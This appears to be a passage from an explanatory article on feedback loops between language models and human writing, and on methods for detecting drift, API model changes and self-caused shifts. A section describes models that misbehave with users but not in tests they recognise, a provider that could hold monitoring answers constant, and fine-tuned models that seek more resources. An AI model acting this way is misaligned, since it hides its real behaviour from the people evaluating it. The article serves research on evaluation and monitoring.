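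People's real use of "delve" followed a different path, falling below where it would have been without ChatGPT. In these equations, a model that underuses the word can lower human use, but only slowly, because a model's rate can be a hundred times the human rate but can't fall below zero. If the model used the word at 0.7 times the human rate, as GPT-5 roughly does with "delve", human use would fall by 1.5% a round. It would take about 37 rounds to get from 17.4 back to 10, after only ten rounds of climbing. In the podcasts, the decline took about as long as the rise, and most of the decline came before GPT-5.

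The equations leave out people's own preferences. If people also move a tenth of the way back towards their original rate each round, human use levels off at 20 instead of climbing forever, and it returns to 10 once c is removed. Use would fall below 10 only if people's preferred rate fell, as it would if they came to dislike a word because it sounded like a chatbot. People have no such reason to avoid words they don't associate with chatbots, which may be why the use of "boast" and "meticulous" stayed elevated in speech, although the podcast data can't confirm this.

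### Whether writing is becoming more alike

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses a similar loop for many writers at once. Each writer has a fixed preferred style and conforms to a shared model to some degree, and the model learns from the writers' texts. The paper proves that the loop always settles if no writer conforms completely.

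Suppose one author prefers to use a construction in 10% of sentences and a second author prefers 30%, and both move three quarters of the way from their preferred rate to the model's. If the model stays at 40%, they end up at 32.5% and 37.5%. If it learns equally from both, it moves to 20%, and they end up at 17.5% and 22.5%. Retraining moves the shared style to the authors' average, but the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 5 in both cases. Personalised models can preserve more of the difference. The theory has no counterpart to the training bias c, so its model has no lasting stylistic bias of its own.

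The main evidence that writing is becoming more uniform comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and covers over 880,000 texts. The researchers measured how much the complexity of writing varied from text to text each month in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, the variation trended downwards in all three. In the abstracts, it was already shrinking before the release and shrank faster afterwards.

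The share of AI-written text in earlier months helped to predict the variation for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for news. The Reddit result is less convincing than it looks, because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and there were only 83 months of data.

Sourati and colleagues provide better evidence about cause. In their experiment, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished texts written before ChatGPT's release. Across datasets and models, rewriting reduced the variation in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50%. The content hardly changed, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals.

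Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that the study found styles converged "without changing the overall meaning". That is right about the rewritten texts, which each kept their own content. But the researchers didn't track whether the range of topics people write about narrowed over the years, so the study can't rule out that ideas converged too.

Kosch and colleagues found little sign of convergence among CHI papers. Within papers, a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 18.9% between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, and sentence lengths varied as much as before. These results don't contradict Sourati and colleagues, because each paper could use a wider vocabulary and still resemble the others more. The share of four-word sequences that appear in more than one paper is a more direct test. It was 0.37–0.41% through the 2010s, rose to 0.42–0.45% in 2021–2025, and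 returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small, began before authors had ChatGPT, and disappeared when chatbot use was probably highest.

### Whether beliefs can lock in

The same kind of loop could affect what people believe. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs and repeat them with added authority until a whole population settles on something false.

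In one mathematical model, N−1 people and one language model estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, tells the language model their current estimate and hears its estimate in return. Everyone combines what they hear with their own evidence by Bayes' rule. People mistakenly treat the language model's estimate as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier reports, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

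Let T₁ be the weight the model gives each person's report, and T₂ the weight each person gives the model's, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Beliefs almost surely fail to converge on the truth if

(N−1) · T₁ · T₂ > 1

Each trip from the people to the model and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by this product. If the product is 1.1, the weight of the earliest measurements grows by 10% per trip, or about 117-fold over 50 trips. A person's own evidence grows only in proportion to the number of measurements. Early errors eventually outweigh everything people have measured since, while confidence keeps rising.

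With 100 people, both weights only have to exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition but acknowledge that trust in each individual tends to fall as a group gets larger. For example, if the model simply averages the reports, T₁ is 1/(N−1) and the product is just T₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the model's opinion more weight than its stated confidence warrants, however large the group is. The theory also leaves out outside checks, such as a person looking up the answer or a model learning from something other than people's opinions.

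In one simulation, a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and also an authority that read all their opinions and announced a summary. The group ended up near one extreme on each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On one topic, it had started out split between two camps. But the simulated people were all copies of one model, their instructions told them how much to trust the authority, and they received no new facts that could correct them. The simulation shows that such a group can lock in to a view, but provides little evidence of how readily people would.

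Qiu and colleagues studied real users' conversations in WildChat, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were in the tree. Over about a year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when WildChat switched to a new model version. Diversity, on their main measure, turned downwards at all three switches they could test. They reason that new versions had learned from more recent human data, so each switch would complete the feedback loop again. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed downwards after new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and the main measure's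 was not (p = 0.07).

A new version may also change what people write because it is better at certain tasks, refuses more requests or attracts different users, and the study can't show that the new version had absorbed earlier users' beliefs. Less varied topics also don't show that people share beliefs, let alone false ones, since two people can discuss the same moral question and disagree about it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why diversity fell after the switches. They suggest randomised experiments, such as using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some users and not for others.

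## Detecting a change in inputs, meanings or behaviour

How a company can detect drift depends on what it can observe. If it learns the correct answers, it can track the model's errors. If it has only the incoming text, it can compare new messages with old ones. The company can check whether the model itself has changed by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the replies.

### Monitoring errors

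The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), needs only a running record of right and wrong answers. After i cases with an error rate of p, the standard deviation of that rate is

s = √( p(1−p) / i )

The method has four steps:

1. After each case, update p and s, and remember the values p_min and s_min that gave the lowest sum p + s so far.
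2. If p + s reaches p_min + 2·s_min, issue a warning and start saving new cases.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 3·s_min, raise the alarm and train a new model on the cases saved since the warning.
4. If the error rate falls again before the alarm, treat the warning as false.

Suppose the message classifier's best record is 10% errors over 1,000 messages. Then s_min is 0.95 percentage points, so the warning comes when p + s reaches 11.9% and the alarm when it reaches 12.8%. If the classifier starts getting 20% of messages wrong, the warning should come after about 110 more messages and the alarm after about 240. If the 10% record covered 10,000 messages, the alarm would take about 640 messages, because the new errors are averaged over a longer record.

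ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids most of this dilution. It keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than would be expected by chance, it drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable, which makes the estimate of that rate more precise, and shrinks after a change. Testing many splits makes it more likely that one will show a difference by chance, so ADWIN requires a larger gap than a single comparison would.

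Both methods respond to one model's errors rather than to P(Y|X) itself, so the choice of model affects what they detect. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran both methods on the same artificial, gradually drifting data with three different models.

| Model | Drifts ADWIN missed | Drifts the Drift Detection Method missed | Cases between ADWIN's false alarms | Cases between the other method's false alarms |
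|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 40% | 70% | 9,728 | 238,456 |
| Decision tree that grows with the data | 20% | 40% | 6,846 | 1,408 |
| The same tree, replacing outdated branches | 30% | 80% | 4,365 | 23,130 |

ADWIN missed fewer drifts with every model, but the method with fewer false alarms varied by model. In a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, Iovine and colleagues found that gradual drift was generally harder to detect than sudden drift. This is a problem for language systems because new word senses usually spread gradually.

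Getting the labels is the bigger obstacle. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that correct labels for safety classifiers rarely arrive in real time, so a problem may stay hidden for days or weeks. Suppose a company receives 100 messages a day and labels a random 20 of them two weeks later. The 240 cases in the example above would take 12 days to arrive and another 14 to label, so the alarm would come 26 days after the change. Labelling the same 20 messages on the day they arrive would cut this to 12 days with the same statistical method.

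### Comparing texts without labels

A company doesn't need labels to test whether new messages differ from old ones. It can convert each message into an embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, and then apply a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

A common choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If k measures how similar two texts are, then

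MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 · average k(old, new)

The result is near zero if old and new texts resemble each other as much as they resemble texts from their own period. Suppose k is 1 for two messages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The classifier's inbox was 60% payment messages, 30% faults and 10% "agent" messages in January, and 20%, 70% and 10% in June. The result is then 0.46 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.32.

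To judge whether 0.32 is large, the company can run a permutation test, which *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) describes for MMD. The test pools the messages, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the result for each split. If only one random split in 100 gives 0.32 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

Another method is to train a classifier to tell old texts from new ones and test it on texts it has not seen. In the inbox example, the best possible classifier would label faults "June" and payments "January" and guess at random for the rest, which would be right 70% of the time. An accuracy near 50% would mean that the classifier had found no difference. An advantage is that people can read the texts that are easiest for the classifier to date, which may show them what changed.

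All these methods can miss concept drift. When "agent" acquired its new sense between June and December, the messages stayed the same, so MMD² is 0.54 + 0.54 − 2 × 0.54 = 0, and a classifier could only guess which month a message came from. Measuring word senses would not help either, since the sentence doesn't show which kind of agent the customer means.

Tests that compare old and new inputs can also raise an alarm over unimportant changes. If the company's app begins adding "Sent from my phone" to every message, a classifier could tell old messages from new ones almost perfectly, though each message should still go to the same team. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

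A monitor that tracks a narrow measure, such as the share of messages about billing, responds quickly to one expected change but misses others. A broad measure covers more kinds of change but takes longer to respond to each. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid choosing between the two by letting the monitor adjust its measure as texts arrive.

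Before each new text, their monitor chooses a function f that it expects to be higher after the change. It compares f for the new text with the average of f over a small set of texts from before the change, and updates a running total:

r = f(new text) − average f(old texts)

new M = (1 + M) · (1 + λr)

The total M is like the money of a gambler who adds one unit for every text and bets a share λ of the total. In one test, mentions of ambience in restaurant reviews rose from 52% to 88%. If f is 1 for a review that mentions ambience and 0 for one that doesn't, and λ is one half, a mention multiplies the money by 1.24 and its absence multiplies it by 0.74. At the old rate, the average multiplier is 1, so M grows on average only by the added unit. At the new rate, the bets increase the money by an average of 18% per review. If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1,000, false alarms should be at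 least 1,000 texts apart on average. This guarantee strictly holds only as the set of old texts becomes very large, but 30 old texts were enough in the experiments.

A version that used a language model to propose what to look for detected the change fastest on the reviews. It settled on questions such as whether a review mentioned the restaurant's ambience. A fixed monitor given the topic in advance was surprisingly slow, apparently because a written description of ambience was a poor guide to where reviews mentioning it lie among the embeddings.

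Zhou and colleagues also tested the monitors on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at a San Francisco hospital system, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change much faster than the fixed ones, but this time plain embeddings worked better than the language model's questions, probably because the update had changed the structure of the whole note. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said the update had improved it, so although the monitors had correctly detected a change, it would have been a mistake to treat the alarm as a sign of failure.

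Monitoring the outputs of an existing classifier takes fewer resources. Leong used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on the scores that four safety classifiers gave to incoming prompts. With a window of 100 prompts, in 86.8% of runs the monitor detected the change and raised no alarm on a matching unchanged stream. Detection took about 40 prompts on average. These changes were easy to detect because most of the new prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were benign. On varied traffic like that of a real product, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless the monitor was recalibrated on such traffic.

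### Many tests and many alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm once in 20 runs. If it is run daily for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. A company that runs 20 such tests every day should expect about 30 false alarms a month. Dividing the 5% among all 600 tests would keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but each test would then need a p-value below about 0.00008, and the company would usually miss small changes.

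Some detectors perform much worse on small samples than their reputation suggests. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. The population stability index, a popular measure that sorts values into bins and compares their shares, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, and on fewer than two days when each had 200. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) hardly ever raised a false alarm, but with default settings it also hardly ever detected a real shift in people's ages. The data were tables of numbers and categories, so the figures won't carry over to text, but detectors for text will also have to trade off false alarms against missed shifts.

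### Repeating a fixed set of prompts

A company can test whether the model has changed by sending it the same prompts on two dates, scoring the replies and comparing the results. Because a model's replies vary even when nothing has changed, the company first has to know how large a difference chance could produce.

Suppose 5% of replies to 1,000 independent prompts contain a certain fault. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is

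√( 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.97 percentage points

To be significant at the 95% level, the difference between the runs must be at least 1.96 times its standard error, or about 1.9 points. Rates of 5% and 6.5% could easily come from the same model. A real change of 1.9 points would be detected only half the time, and a change has to be about 2.7 points to be detected 80% of the time. Detecting a change half that size equally often takes four times as many prompts.

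Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan found that the similarity between replies to paraphrases could triple the variance of a comparison. With 1,000 prompts, that would widen the 1.9-point margin to 3.3 points. Comparing the two runs question by question can narrow the margin again.

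The best-known early study of this kind is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor soon objected to two of its measures. The first version of the study tested whether the models could identify primes but used only prime numbers, so a model that switched from usually guessing "yes" to usually guessing "no" appeared to lose nearly all its ability. The study also counted code as a failure if it did not run exactly as returned, and the June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code. Both results show a change in behaviour but not a loss of skill, though the change in formatting could still break a program that relied on the old format.

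Kaplan built a more careful test and checked it on models with known changes. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The models then answered 30 unrelated questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would take more resources or influence than their task needed. A model counted as aligned if it declined to take more.

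The first check was to run each model twice with nothing changed. The 95% interval for the difference between runs excluded zero in 2 of 40 pairs, the number expected by chance. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, relative to a model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (does not reason first) |
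|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but gave aligned answers 30 points less often when it was off. Even a little reasoning hid most of the difference. In a separate run, also with 75% harmful answers, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning cut the drift from 21 points to 5, although the model usually hit the limit before it had finished.

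It isn't clear why. The model's written reasoning was aligned about as often as its replies, so it was not reasoning its way to a bad answer and then concealing it. Perhaps training on direct answers mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Whatever the cause, a test covers only the reasoning setting it used. Operators do change that setting, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026, and a model that passed with long reasoning could then fail even though it had no further training. The experiment used two small models that were deliberately fine-tuned, so the size of the effect in a leading model is unknown.

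A preliminary run also shows that combining many tests into one score can hide drift. Averaged over seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful model showed no detectable drift, although its score on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. The model's internal activations gave an earlier but less specific signal than its behaviour with reasoning on. Training on correct advice alone shifted the activation reading for power-seeking about twice as much as the harmful content added to it, even though the model's behaviour on power-seeking questions did not get worse.

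### Models that change behind the same name

Most companies use language models through a provider's API and cannot inspect the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect changes to a model from outside. The method sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several replies from each period and compares the averages with a permutation test.

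In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for repeating 100 algebra questions. The researchers tracked 189 real services from ten providers for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes, though one said it made changes regularly.

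The method can detect that something changed, but it can't identify the change or tell whether answers got worse. It requires log probabilities, which only 23% of the services reachable through one large gateway returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) removes this requirement by searching for prompts where two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model noticeably alters how often each one appears. This approach costs a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output text.

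A company can use a simple alarm like this to decide when to repeat a more demanding test. Facchini's audit of how models judge start-up founders shows why such tests need repeating. Within a year, gpt-4.1's premium for elite universities shrank, and its advantage for founders with French names over those with white American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. A joint test of the audit's nine effects showed a change (p = 0.005), but no single effect passed the strictest correction for multiple tests. A repeat five weeks later helps rule out ordinary variation, at least for the elite premium, which had moved about ten times as far over the year as over those five weeks.

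The other three models from the first audit were no longer available in the same way, and their successors differed from them. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than the other group and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in amounts fell to about €9,000, but the gap in funding rates rose to 33 points. An auditor who measured only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported an improvement.

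Facchini concludes that an audit describes a model on a certain date and expires when the provider changes the model, even if the bias persists in some form. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, while the providers in the study promise between zero and six months' notice before they retire a model. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice but gave three. No contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same, and providers announced replacements on their websites, not in the model's responses. OpenAI's documentation also acknowledges that changes to its infrastructure, made a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model.

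### When the judge changes or the model recognises the test

Companies often use another language model, called a judge, to score the replies, and the judge can change too. Suppose 5% of replies are flattering on both dates. In the first run, the judge flags 90% of the flattering replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which gives a measured rate of 5.5%. If an updated judge flags 98% of the flattering replies and 3% of the others, the measured rate rises to 7.8%. The 2.3-point increase exceeds the 1.9-point margin, even though the model that writes the replies has not changed.

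The remedy is to keep the old replies and score them and the new ones with the same judge. Kaplan argues that the judge then doesn't have to be more capable than the model, because its errors largely cancel in the comparison. The judge can still understate a change. The study's medical judge recognised 77% of answers known to be harmful, so a rise of ten points in harmful answers would look like a rise of about eight. A change that the judge can't recognise would not show up at all.

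A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test is harder to correct for. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real conversations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 20% of the test prompts, the measured rate is 8%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%, even though it misbehaves just as often with users. Kaplan cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

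Kaplan's own questions scored an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests. But the most test-like questions did not show less drift than the others, which is evidence against the idea that the model's recognition of tests explains those results. This finding is little evidence about a model that deliberately hides a change. A provider could also recognise a monitoring query such as "x" and keep the answer to it constant. Prompts taken unpredictably from real use are harder to recognise, but a company can compare two versions of a model on new prompts only while it can still run both.

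## Finding out whether the system caused the change

A drift detector can show that something changed, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the share of support messages containing "cancel" rises from 4% to 9%. If a price increase has made more customers want to leave, the company should retrain its classifier on the new messages. If customers have instead learned that "cancel" gets them to a human, they may adjust again after retraining, so the company should probably change the routing rule. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that updating a model can cause new drift.

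Ordinary detectors can't distinguish self-caused drift from external drift, because they only compare data or errors from different periods. They can also miss self-caused drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) simulated classifiers whose predictions brought in more cases of the kind they had classified. The Drift Detection Method found none of this drift, because the feedback made errors rarer. ADWIN found most of it, but it also responds to external drift.

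Records of past predictions often aren't enough to tell whether the system caused the change either. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same input, it is in general impossible to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the input using its records. Suppose every message containing "cancel" goes to a human and few of those customers leave. The human may have persuaded them to stay, or they may never have meant to leave. The records are more informative if the predictions were partly random, or if the system used a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, messages scoring 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly alike but are routed differently, so a jump in outcomes at 0.5 is evidence that the routing had an effect. Either way, the company must have stored the predictions along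 with the outcomes.

### Imposing a pattern on the predictions

CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, the method that Gower-Winter and colleagues propose, replaces some or all of the model's predictions with an artificial pattern:

1. Divide one input feature into bands and give neighbouring bands opposite labels, regardless of the right answers.
2. After a fixed number of cases, called a trial, swap the labels, and keep swapping them after every trial.
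3. Compare the first and last cases of each trial to see how much more or less common the correctly labelled cases became, and do the same for the wrongly labelled ones.
4. Test whether these two sets of changes differ by more than chance allows.

The swaps separate the two causes. Suppose a comment filter allows short comments and blocks long ones for 1,000 comments, then does the reverse, and people write more of whatever gets through. The filter raises the share of short comments by ten points in the first trial and lowers it by ten in the second. If people are also moving to phones, which adds three points per trial, the changes are +13 and −7. Their average, 3, is the external trend, and half the difference between them, 10, is the effect of the filter. (The method itself tests only whether there is an effect, not how large it is.)

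In simulations of 100,000 cases, the method worked fairly well when external and self-caused drift were mixed. Detection dropped sharply only when sudden external changes came more often than once per trial. Slow external drift had little effect in the main tests, but the researchers explain that if it happens to move a cluster of cases from one band to the next during a trial, the method wrongly counts the movement as a response to the predictions.

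The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20% across experiments, although each test used a 1% threshold. The researchers call this low, but it is high for a method meant to identify a cause. In one set of runs testing self-cancelling feedback, the alarm rate was 10% with no feedback and 4% with the weakest feedback, so the method could not detect an effect that small.

The method assumes that people respond within a trial and that their new cases mostly stay in the same band. It also works best before the model has had much influence. Detection fell from 100% to 58% when an ordinary classifier handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The classifier had quickly pushed the data into a steady state, which left no further drift to detect. A company whose system has run for years could therefore get a negative result even though the system still shapes what people write.

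The main drawback is that the method deliberately introduces errors. Each band has the wrong label about half the time, so 100,000 imposed predictions would include about 50,000 mistakes, compared with 9,000 for a classifier that is 91% accurate. This would be unacceptable in a system that handles medical advice or threats of violence. The method also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of cases were fraud, and nobody has yet shown that it works on naturally occurring feedback, since the researchers added the feedback to every dataset. A chatbot developer could try a milder version by alternating between two harmless phrasings and checking whether users' wording changes to match.

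### Testing for influence before release

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes a test of whether a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, which would cause concept drift. The company can run this test while it collects training data, before it has trained a model. It assigns each case one of two predictions at random, acts on that prediction and compares the outcomes. The checkerboard pattern instead tests for changes in which cases arrive.

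If the outcome occurs with probability p₀ after one prediction and p₁ after the other, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

N = 3.84 · [2(p₀+p₁) − (p₀+p₁)²] / [2(p₀−p₁)²]

For example, if 50% of customers leave after one prediction and 60% after the other, the formula gives 190 customers per group. If the rates are 50% and 51%, it gives about 19,200. These are minimums, because a test of that size would still miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many customers. Some effects are therefore too small to detect with any practical number of random predictions.

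Gower-Winter and Krempl applied the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87). They suggest that position may not matter to women, but a similar effect among women could easily have gone unnoticed, because the effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. The test also misses an effect that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it equally for others.

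### Estimating the strength of the feedback

A developer who has already retrained twice may be able to calculate the feedback strength from the models themselves. In Hardt's model of approval scores, subtracting one round's equation from the next removes the stable signal:

f(t+2) − f(t+1) = b/(1+δ) · (f(t+1) − f(t))

The feedback strength b is therefore the ratio of a change in score to the change before it, multiplied by 1+δ. If a phrasing's score goes from 0 to 1 to 1.5, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so without a penalty b is 0.5. The signal contributes 1 per round, and the score will settle at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The developer can calculate this stable point without waiting for retraining to reach it. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, the same scores would give b = 0.75.

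This works only if the signal and the feedback both stay constant. If the signal changes and there is no penalty, the second change in the score is b times the first plus the change in the signal, so the ratio no longer gives b.

| True b | Signal in the two rounds | Scores | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, then 1 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1, then 1.5 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, then 1.25 | 0, 1, 1.75 | 0.75 |
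| 0.5 | 1, then 0.5 | 0, 1, 1 | 0 |

The first two rows have identical scores, although feedback causes all of the second rise in the first row and an external change in readers' tastes causes all of it in the second. More rounds help only a little. A fourth score of 1.75 would fit either constant feedback or an external trend that is levelling off. This limitation is serious because, as Lee and Zrnic observe, the model alone rarely causes real drift. Sampling error is also a problem once the scores have nearly settled, since the ratio then compares two tiny changes.

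Adding random noise to the predictions avoids the confusion with external drift. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, then check whether the next predictions are higher where that number was positive:

estimated b = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

If adding 0.1 to a prediction raises the next one by 0.05 on average, b is 0.5. External drift is unrelated to the noise the developer adds at random, so it makes the estimate of b less precise but doesn't bias it. With 10,000 predictions and standard deviations of 0.1 for the noise and 0.5 for ordinary variation, the standard error is 0.5/(0.1 × √10,000) = 0.05.

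The noise can be small enough to do little harm, much less than a checkerboard would. In a pilot study, Wager and colleagues added artificial feedback to about 50,000 records from a search engine's classifier, and the method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback. But the noise averages out over many predictions, so the method can't detect a response to the system as a whole, such as users losing trust in it.

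### Comparing groups of users

A company can measure the effect of a whole system by withholding it from randomly chosen users. If "cancel" appears in 9% of messages from customers with the new routing and 5% of messages from those without it, the routing accounts for four percentage points. If both groups started at 4%, something other than the routing caused the remaining one-point rise.

A company that plans to give everyone the system can release it to groups in random order. In this invented example, the routing adds three points and a price increase in month 2 adds two points.

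| Messages containing "cancel" | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, release in month 1 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Group B, release in month 2 | 4% | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| Group C, release in month 3 | 4% | 4% | 6% | 9% |

The price increase affects every group in the same month, while the routing affects each group only once it is released there. In month 2, group C shows what would have happened without the routing. From month 3, every group has the routing, so the company can't measure effects that take longer to appear. The random order matters because customers who volunteer for an early release may already write differently from other customers.

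Comparing users of two versions of a system can show only how the versions' effects differ. If both versions lead people to write in short fragments, the two groups will look alike, and the comparison won't reveal that change.

### When the comparison group changes too

These experiments are valid only if the system doesn't affect people who lack it, but customers talk to one another. Suppose the use of "cancel" is 4% without the routing. The routing adds two percentage points among customers who have it, and word of mouth adds up to four more for everyone, in proportion to the share of customers with the routing. If half the customers have it, use is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8% among them and 4 + 2 = 6% among the rest. The measured effect is two points, although a full release would raise use by six points, from 4% to 10%.

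Randomising whole communities instead of individuals keeps more of the conversation within each group, but it makes the experiment less precise. If users in the same community are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05, 100 communities of 100 users provide only as much information as about 1,700 independent users. Communities also pick up language from outside, so someone who has never used a chatbot can still learn its vocabulary from a podcast.

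For this reason, researchers may do better to compare words instead of people, as the synthetic control study of podcasts did. A developer could also pick one word at random from each of several hundred pairs of synonyms and have a chatbot favour it for all users. Researchers could then measure how much the favoured words gained on their synonyms in public speech, and any spread to non-users would be part of the measured effect instead of a source of error. But this measure would overstate the rise of a favoured word if people also used its synonym less.

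Groups can also affect each other through shared training data. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a new video recommender that puts more weight on viewing time and so recommends longer videos. If the old and new recommenders train on pooled viewing records, the new one changes the old one's recommendations too. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this "symbiosis bias" and reports evidence of it from a large test on a global recommender.

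Training each version only on its own group's data removes this path but leaves each version with less data to learn from. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete isolation is often infeasible. The video paper instead keeps the pooled data but weights each record by how likely it is to have come from the version in training. The same problem would arise if two versions of a chatbot learned from a common pool of thumbs-up ratings, because the old version could pick up the new one's behavior, which would shrink the difference between them.

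### What a test of short-term approval leaves out

Even an uncontaminated experiment measures only the outcomes the company chose, and only while the test runs. Suppose that in the first week, users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the answers they rate from a candid chatbot and 76% of those they rate from a flattering one. The company records a six-point gain but doesn't learn whether the flattered users later made worse decisions, whether they will tire of the flattery, or how their ratings will affect the next model.

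A longer test can also mislead if it counts only the people who stay. Suppose a fifth of the flattering version's users dislike it and approve of 40% of its answers, while the rest approve of 85%, which gives the average of 76%. If the first group leaves, approval rises to 85% even though the chatbot hasn't improved. To avoid this error, the company has to follow everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stopped using it.

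OpenAI later wrote that its A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. In its first statement, OpenAI had also admitted that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time".

### What an outside researcher can establish

Researchers outside the company usually can't withhold the system, add noise to its predictions or inspect its rewards. OpenAI inspected its own rewards when it traced the goblins to one of them. *Outer Limits* (2026) notes that independent researchers have often relied on observational data, even as platforms have restricted access to it, and that such data supports causal conclusions only with further assumptions.

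Outsiders can still run experiments without the company's cooperation by changing what volunteers see on their own screens. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged Google search results for more than 80 people over five months and about 57,000 searches. Moving the top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half.

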